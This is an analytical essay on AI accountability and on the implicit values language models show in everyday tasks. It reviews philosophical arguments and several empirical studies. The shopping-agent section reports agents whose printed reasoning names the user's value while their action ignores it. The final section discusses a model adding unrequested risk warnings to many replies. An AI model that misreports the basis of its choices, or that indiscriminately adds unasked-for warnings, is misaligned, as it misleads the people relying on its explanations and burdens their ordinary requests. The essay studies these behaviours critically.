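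In UAlbany's interview *Beyond the Algorithm*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella says that systems such as ChatGPT aren't agents in the way people are, yet they make autonomous decisions that affect people's lives. They don't share the obligations that people have to one another, so it isn't clear that anyone can hold them responsible. If they aren't responsible, someone has to work out who is. Buccella warns that each "accountability vacuum" gives someone an opportunity to profit or to hurt others with impunity.

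AIhub traces everything a system does to human choices, while Buccella leaves open who is responsible for what a system produces on its own. Her answer seems closer to the truth about coding agents, and AIhub's about Robodebt, where people chose the averaging rule and some of them knew what was wrong with it. A company also has less reason to investigate its own defaults if it expects to be protected by the lack of a clearly responsible person. This is a good argument for naming that person before a system goes into use, when nobody yet knows what they might be blamed for.

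### Someone who knows what it means

The philosopher Christine Susienka doesn't think it is enough to name a responsible person after the event. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), she argues that some decisions would be unjust if a machine made them, even if every human expert agreed with the result. These decisions affect a person's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty. Her examples include a sentence of life in prison and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment.

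Susienka starts from the duties that doctors have to their patients, and judges to the defendants in their courts, but that strangers don't have. Doctors and judges also owe these people what the philosopher Stephen Darwall in 1977 called recognition respect, which everyone is due simply as a person. She considers a failure to show it especially serious in such relationships. She thinks that showing it in a grave decision requires someone who appreciates what the decision means for this particular life, endorses the decision and tells the person. A machine can't do this, because it isn't vulnerable as we are and can't take responsibility. A doctor who merely reads out a machine's conclusion doesn't do it either. The patient therefore loses something even if the conclusion is right.

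One of Susienka's complaints is that machines judge people by statistics. She says a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him in a few ways. But she goes too far when she adds that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A doctor who ignored survival rates when advising a patient would treat him worse. The patient can reasonably ask the doctor to also look for whatever makes his case different.

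A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either. A judge with a hundred cases to get through in a morning may not feel the weight of any of them. Susienka sees a similar problem with letting a person override the machine, because people are under strong pressure to accept its conclusions and efficiency usually depends on their doing so. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. A right to a human decision would therefore have to include enough time for the person to consider the case.

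A right to a human decision could also lead to deaths. If 1,000 people are entitled to an expensive treatment, and human officials would wrongly refuse 50 of them while a program would wrongly refuse 20, then leaving the decision to the officials means 30 more people go without treatment. Many patients would prefer the program. Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased judges may want a machine to decide. She wants us to admit that we give something up when it does, and she leaves it to public debate to settle which cases a right to a human decision should cover.

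### Nine weeks, three at a time

Susienka's argument concerns high-stakes decisions, so it seems not to apply to the booking program. Moving a check-up by a week doesn't call for a solemn conversation. This limit is sensible, because requiring human recognition in every automated decision would make most of them impossible. But it depends on knowing in advance which decisions are grave, and the booking for a possible melanoma may look like any other.

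Small harms can also add up without anyone reviewing them. Suppose the clinic requires a person to approve any decision that delays a patient by more than eight weeks. A woman with a chronic illness loses a slot to someone else and waits another three weeks. The same thing happens twice more. She has now waited nine extra weeks, but nobody has looked at her case because no single decision delayed her by more than three. A job applicant rejected by ten employers using the same program is in a similar position, except that no employer can see the other nine rejections.

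The clinic could fix its rule by counting each patient's total delay and sending her to the receptionist once it passes eight weeks. The employers' problem is harder because someone would have to collect records from all of them, which the applicant might not want. Counting by person also misses small harms spread across many people. When scheduling software makes Black patients wait longer, as at the clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied, each wait may be only minutes, and even each patient's total may be too small to cause alarm. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups. For such harm, someone needs to be responsible for the rule and its results, whether or not anyone reviews the individual bookings.

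Susienka's other argument applies to more ordinary decisions than she applies it to. She thinks handing over judgement also harms the people who used to exercise it, because they lose their abilities and their sense of responsibility for their society. She draws on John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on people taking part in forming its values. She says the damage may be slight in a single case but grows as the practice spreads.

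If so, the number of decisions people hand over matters, as well as how serious each one is. A judge may pass a life sentence only a few times in a career, whereas a receptionist decides dozens of times a day whom to help, and probably learns from this to notice people in pain. After five years of leaving the waiting list to a program, she might be less able to judge the hard cases it sends her. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing staff at clinics that automate all their bookings with staff at clinics that automate only some. It suggests a reason to leave her a few easy cases too, even though the program could handle them well.

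## What values do language models show in ordinary tasks?

Someone who asks an AI assistant to order a fruit basket probably won't say whether buying from a local farmer is worth an extra $5, so the assistant has to decide. Most such assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Nobody writes a rule for fruit baskets into these models, so researchers have to give a model the task to find out which basket it tends to choose.

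### Fruit baskets and study groups

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 everyday tasks to six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. They chose tasks that seemed likely to bring out one of seven values, such as environmentalism, privacy or diversity. Each model did every task 100 times, starting afresh each time. For comparison, 100 paid online workers in the United States did each task once.

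All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 of the 30 tasks. At least some models differed from one another on 27 tasks, and every model differed from every other on seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the crowdworkers on all 30. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came closest to the crowdworkers, but each was statistically indistinguishable from them on only four tasks.

One task was to divide ten students into two study groups, given their midterm scores. The researchers measured the gap between the two groups' average scores. Suppose the scores run from 50 to 95 in steps of five. Putting the top five students in one group and the bottom five in the other gives averages of 85 and 60, a gap of 25 points. Mixing strong and weak students can reduce the gap to 1 point. In the study, the crowdworkers' average gap was 6.2 points and GPT-4o's was 4.6. The other five models averaged between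 17.2 and 28 points because they usually put the strong students together.

This is a morally significant decision, though a small one, because the weaker students may learn less if nobody in their group can explain the material. Separate groups also have an advantage, since each can work at its own pace. A teacher could weigh these considerations against each other, but the results don't show whether any model did. A program that sorted the students by score and cut the list in half would produce the same wide gap.

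The shopping tasks show how hard it is to infer a model's values from consistent choices. In one task, a fruit basket cost $50 at a farmers' market, 11% more than the $45 it cost at a chain store. Claude always bought from the market, as did 76% of the crowdworkers, but the other five models each did so at most 5% of the time. In another task, all six models always paid 20% more for a battery ($15 instead of $12.50) to buy it from a shop that doesn't sell its customers' data, while only 70% of the crowdworkers did. The fruit basket choices therefore don't show that the five models care more about price in general than people do.

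When the researchers changed the order of the options in some of the tasks, all six models made substantially different choices, although no order made them choose as people did. A value shouldn't depend on the order of a list, so the models may not actually put privacy far above local business, even if their choices suggest it.

### Is a difference a mistake?

A model isn't necessarily wrong when its answers differ from those of 100 Americans, and some of the differences are tiny. In a task about restaurant bills, the crowdworkers left an average tip of 19.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro left 18.9%. The difference was still statistically significant because the test compares the whole spread of answers, not just the averages. GPT-3.5's average tip of 9% matters more, since about 20% is usual in the United States. On a $50 meal, the waiter would get $4.50 instead of about $10.

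The crowdworkers are also an imperfect standard. They weren't spending their own money, and after a few tasks they could probably guess that the study was about ethics. Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have picked whatever looked most ethical. The share who would pay extra at a real farmers' market might be lower than 76%.

The researchers want an assistant to find out what its own user would buy, by asking her or by learning from her earlier choices. They would not be satisfied with one that matched the crowdworkers perfectly, for example by buying the greener of two products 60% of the time because 60% of people would buy it. In the study, only GPT-4o and Gemini ever asked a clarifying question, and they did so only occasionally.

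This seems right for fruit baskets, where the user pays the bill. It is less convincing when the choice mainly affects somebody else. A teacher may like to separate strong students from weak ones, but her preference doesn't settle what is fair to the students. An assistant that learned her preference would repeat any unfairness in every class she taught.

We can sometimes recognise a model's mistake without comparing its choices to those of crowdworkers. In one task, the models had to make an email more professional, and the sender's signature included a quotation from the Quran. Crowdworkers kept the quotation 46% of the time and Claude 27%, while Gemini never kept it. Either choice is defensible, but when the researchers tried quotations from other religions, Claude's behaviour varied sharply by religion. Removing one religion's scripture while keeping another's is unfair, even if crowdworkers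 would often do the same.

The count of 21 tasks out of 30 is also weak evidence of how often models and people differ in daily use, because the researchers picked tasks that would bring out values. They collected most of their data in August and September 2024, and all six models now have successors. The figures are therefore better evidence that such leanings exist than of how any current assistant will behave.

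### Agents that shop

An AI agent can buy a fruit basket online instead of only suggesting one to the user. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues tested four agents on copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites. The 14 tasks included buying milk, booking a flight and choosing a coffee shop to work in. In 55 of the 427 completed runs, the agents received only the task. In the rest, the researchers added that the user held a value, such as tradition or frugality, or had a more concrete preference, such as vegan food.

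Without guidance, the agents tended to choose cheaper items and items with high ratings or bestseller badges, which the researchers describe as frugality and conformity. The headphones they bought were, on average, cheaper than about 90% of those on offer. The milk was cheaper than about 70% of the alternatives, and the shoes cost $44.26 on average, compared with a mean price of about $50.

These results are suggestive, but 55 runs across 14 tasks and four agents is only about one run per combination, and the price figures probably rest on about a dozen purchases. The names of the values also imply more than the choices show. A person who buys well-reviewed headphones may not want to conform, since good reviews are some evidence that the headphones work. An agent that simply took an item near the top of the page would look frugal whenever that item was cheap.

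Guidance generally changed what the agents chose. They picked organic products when the user valued universalism, defined as concern for all people and for nature, and looked for family-owned businesses when she valued tradition. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a morally guided decision, because a consideration the agent had represented changed the outcome. But the user had supplied that consideration, and the agent only had to work out what it meant for buying milk or coffee. Even if an agent followed the user's values faithfully, its purchase would not be an answerable choice, which also requires understanding and responsibility.

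The agents also printed their reasoning as they worked, so the researchers could compare this reasoning with the agents' actions. In runs that only partly fitted the user's value, the agent often named the value and then did something else. One agent set out to find a family-owned or long-established café for a user who valued tradition, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Others described a choice in environmental terms but took the item with the bigger discount.

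Discount badges seemed to cause much of the agents' failure to follow the user's values. When the user valued frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. In the runs with a stated value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps on pages with promotional badges and 5.9 on pages without them. Agents whose choices fitted the value also tended to take more steps than agents whose choices didn't. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because an agent has to compare headphones to find the cheapest pair.

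Acting for the right reasons, as Purves and colleagues understand it, is a demanding test. The café agent failed an easier test, which was whether its action fit the reason it had just printed. Even when an agent's action fits its printed reason, that reason may have played no part in the choice. Researchers could check this by changing the reason and seeing whether the choice changes too, which is roughly what they did when they gave different users different values.

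### Answering a moral question and noticing one

Suppose someone asks a model whether an appointment should go to a patient with a suspicious mole or one with a mild rash. The question is easy, partly because it mentions only the facts that matter. Now suppose a clinic asks the model to fill a gap on Thursday from a list of 40 patients, with columns for phone numbers, insurance and notes. One note reads "mole darker since spring". Nobody has asked a moral question, but the model will choose badly unless it notices that this note matters more than anything else on the list.

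A model, like a person, could answer moral questions well but be bad at noticing them. Noticing is often the more important ability in ordinary decisions, because a request to fill a gap or tidy up an email rarely comes with a warning that somebody could lose out. It is also necessary for any morally guided decision, since a decision-maker can't weigh a consideration it hasn't noticed.

Most tests of models' moral judgement measure only how models answer moral questions that have been picked out for them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who write test cases make the moral issue easier to spot by leaving out irrelevant details, using words such as "steal" or "lie" that show what is at stake, and ending with a forced choice. The dilemmas that LaCroix criticised as benchmarks also make the issue easier to spot.

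Delphi, a research system from 2021, was an earlier attempt to teach a program everyday moral judgement. Kilov and colleagues think it modelled common moral intuitions well but lacked the deeper competence that moral reasoning requires. They compare such systems to a program that predicts how people will answer sums, which might predict every answer correctly, including the mistakes, without being any good at arithmetic.

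In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people read 12 stories from earlier research. For each story, they listed the morally relevant features, explained how much each mattered and why, reached a verdict, and noted what other information would help. The researchers then asked 590 other people to compare the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five measures, and four did better at picking out the relevant features.

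For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, so that the models could not have been trained on them. They removed the morally loaded language and hid the relevant details among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than the lay people at picking out the relevant features, while the other three models did about as well as people. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how much each feature mattered. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a clear verdict. A group of professional philosophers did not differ significantly from the lay people on any measure.

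The gap was moderate. By the researchers' estimates, judges would prefer Claude's list of features to the lay person's about 41% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The lay answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. Still, Claude's list would have won about 53% of such comparisons in the first experiment, so the way a story is written seems to affect how competent a model looks.

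Even the second experiment doesn't test whether a model would notice a moral question by itself, because the researchers still asked for the morally relevant features. A model asked for these will, in effect, search for a moral problem, as a person would. Arunasalam and colleagues used everyday tasks with no such instruction, but they recorded only what the models produced. We therefore can't tell whether a model that separated the strong students from the weak ones overlooked the weak ones or considered them and went ahead anyway.

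Researchers could test whether a model notices what matters by giving it the same booking task twice, once with the note about the mole and once without it, and never mentioning ethics. If the patient moved up the list when the note was included, the note would have made a difference. The researchers would also need to try an irrelevant note, such as one about the patient's favourite football team. If that moved her up too, the model would be reacting to any extra text rather than noticing what matters.

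### A bad smell before the question

Irrelevant text can change a model's moral answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, drew on experiments suggesting that people help others more when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. The researchers collected 30 short passages and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A passage might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They added these distractors before questions from three existing sets and tested four models with the passages and two with the pictures.

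Unpleasant passages generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, and made them judge other people's behaviour more harshly. The largest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, its average probability of choosing the right action fell by more than 30 percentage points.

The 30-point drop is an extreme. Pleasant and neutral passages also made the same model worse, and the largest average fall from neutral to unpleasant passages was a little over 10 points. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from adding an irrelevant passage of any kind. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four that isn't a small open model, showed no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions. Pictures had weaker effects than passages. The most capable current models may be less affected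 than small ones, though the experiment doesn't show that they are immune.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to them. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case the distractor concerned a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, and Qwen3-4B's printed reasoning included the idea that the user might therefore be in a bad mood. The model was treating the passage as a clue to what someone in that position would probably do, although the question was what they should do. Kilov and colleagues warned about this confusion between predicting people's answers and getting the right one.

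A foul smell earlier in the day shouldn't change a decision that comes from weighing moral considerations. Shaw and colleagues therefore give reason to doubt that the small models' answers come from any stable weighing. But the experiments on people that inspired the study would cast the same doubt on human choices. Most of us would still say that a man who ignores a stranger because a lawnmower is running nearby has made a moral choice, though a bad one, and that he could have done better if he had paid attention.

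### Values in real conversations

Researchers invented all these tasks, and users may ask for quite different things. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude then labelled the values in each conversation, so nobody had to read users' messages. A value was any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence the reply.

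The researchers found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). A plumber who turns up on time and explains the bill shows all three, but we wouldn't usually call that a moral choice. More obviously moral values tended to appear in particular settings. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in Claude's advice about relationships, and "harm prevention" when Claude resisted what a user wanted.

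Claude strongly resisted users in only 3% of the conversations, mostly when they wanted something harmful or unethical, such as hacking techniques. It was also more likely to state its values openly when it resisted or tried to redirect a user. The moral question in these conversations is fairly obvious, so we can learn little from them about an ordinary request, such as one to fill a gap on Thursday.

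Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time. But a label can fit a reply without showing how the model arrived at it. If Claude advises someone to be honest with her sister, "honesty" fairly describes the reply whether the model weighed honesty against kindness or produced the advice people most often give.

The labels may also rest on little evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives outside researchers guidance on the company's tool for analysing conversations, warns that when Claude has to make a judgement about every conversation, it will make one even with very little to go on. Claude might infer, for instance, that a user dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations. Huang and colleagues allowed for conversations with no values, but a value such as "thoroughness" is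 easy to find in almost any long answer, and only 1.4% of conversations were labelled as having none.

In July 2026 Anthropic published newer data in *Claude's values across models and languages*. The sample was 309,815 conversations, divided evenly among three models and 20 languages. The Decoder dates the conversations to two weeks in May. The researchers grouped thousands of values under 339 headings and looked for those that tended to appear together. They found four scales, including deference to caution and warmth to rigour, which together captured only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

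The models differed even after the researchers had allowed for the topic, the task and the values that users expressed. Opus 4.7 leaned furthest towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned furthest towards deference and warmth. Their average caution scores were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 60% of the time. The difference is small in a single conversation, but a company that switches its users from one model to the other shifts the balance across all their conversations.

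Claude's replies also differed by language, with the warmest in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is. Neither could know this from their own conversation. The company doesn't yet know what causes the variation, or how much of it users would want.

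Opus 4.7 stood out partly for warning users about risks they hadn't asked about. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model may pick up a consideration without a prompt, but it isn't enough to show that the model can tell which requests are risky. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests involve a risk worth mentioning. One model adds a warning to 600 replies and covers 45 of those risks, while another adds only 60 warnings and covers 40. The first misses fewer risks, but the second is much better at telling which requests are risky. At the clinic, a program like the first would flag more than half the patients on the list, and the receptionist would still have to find the patient with the mole.
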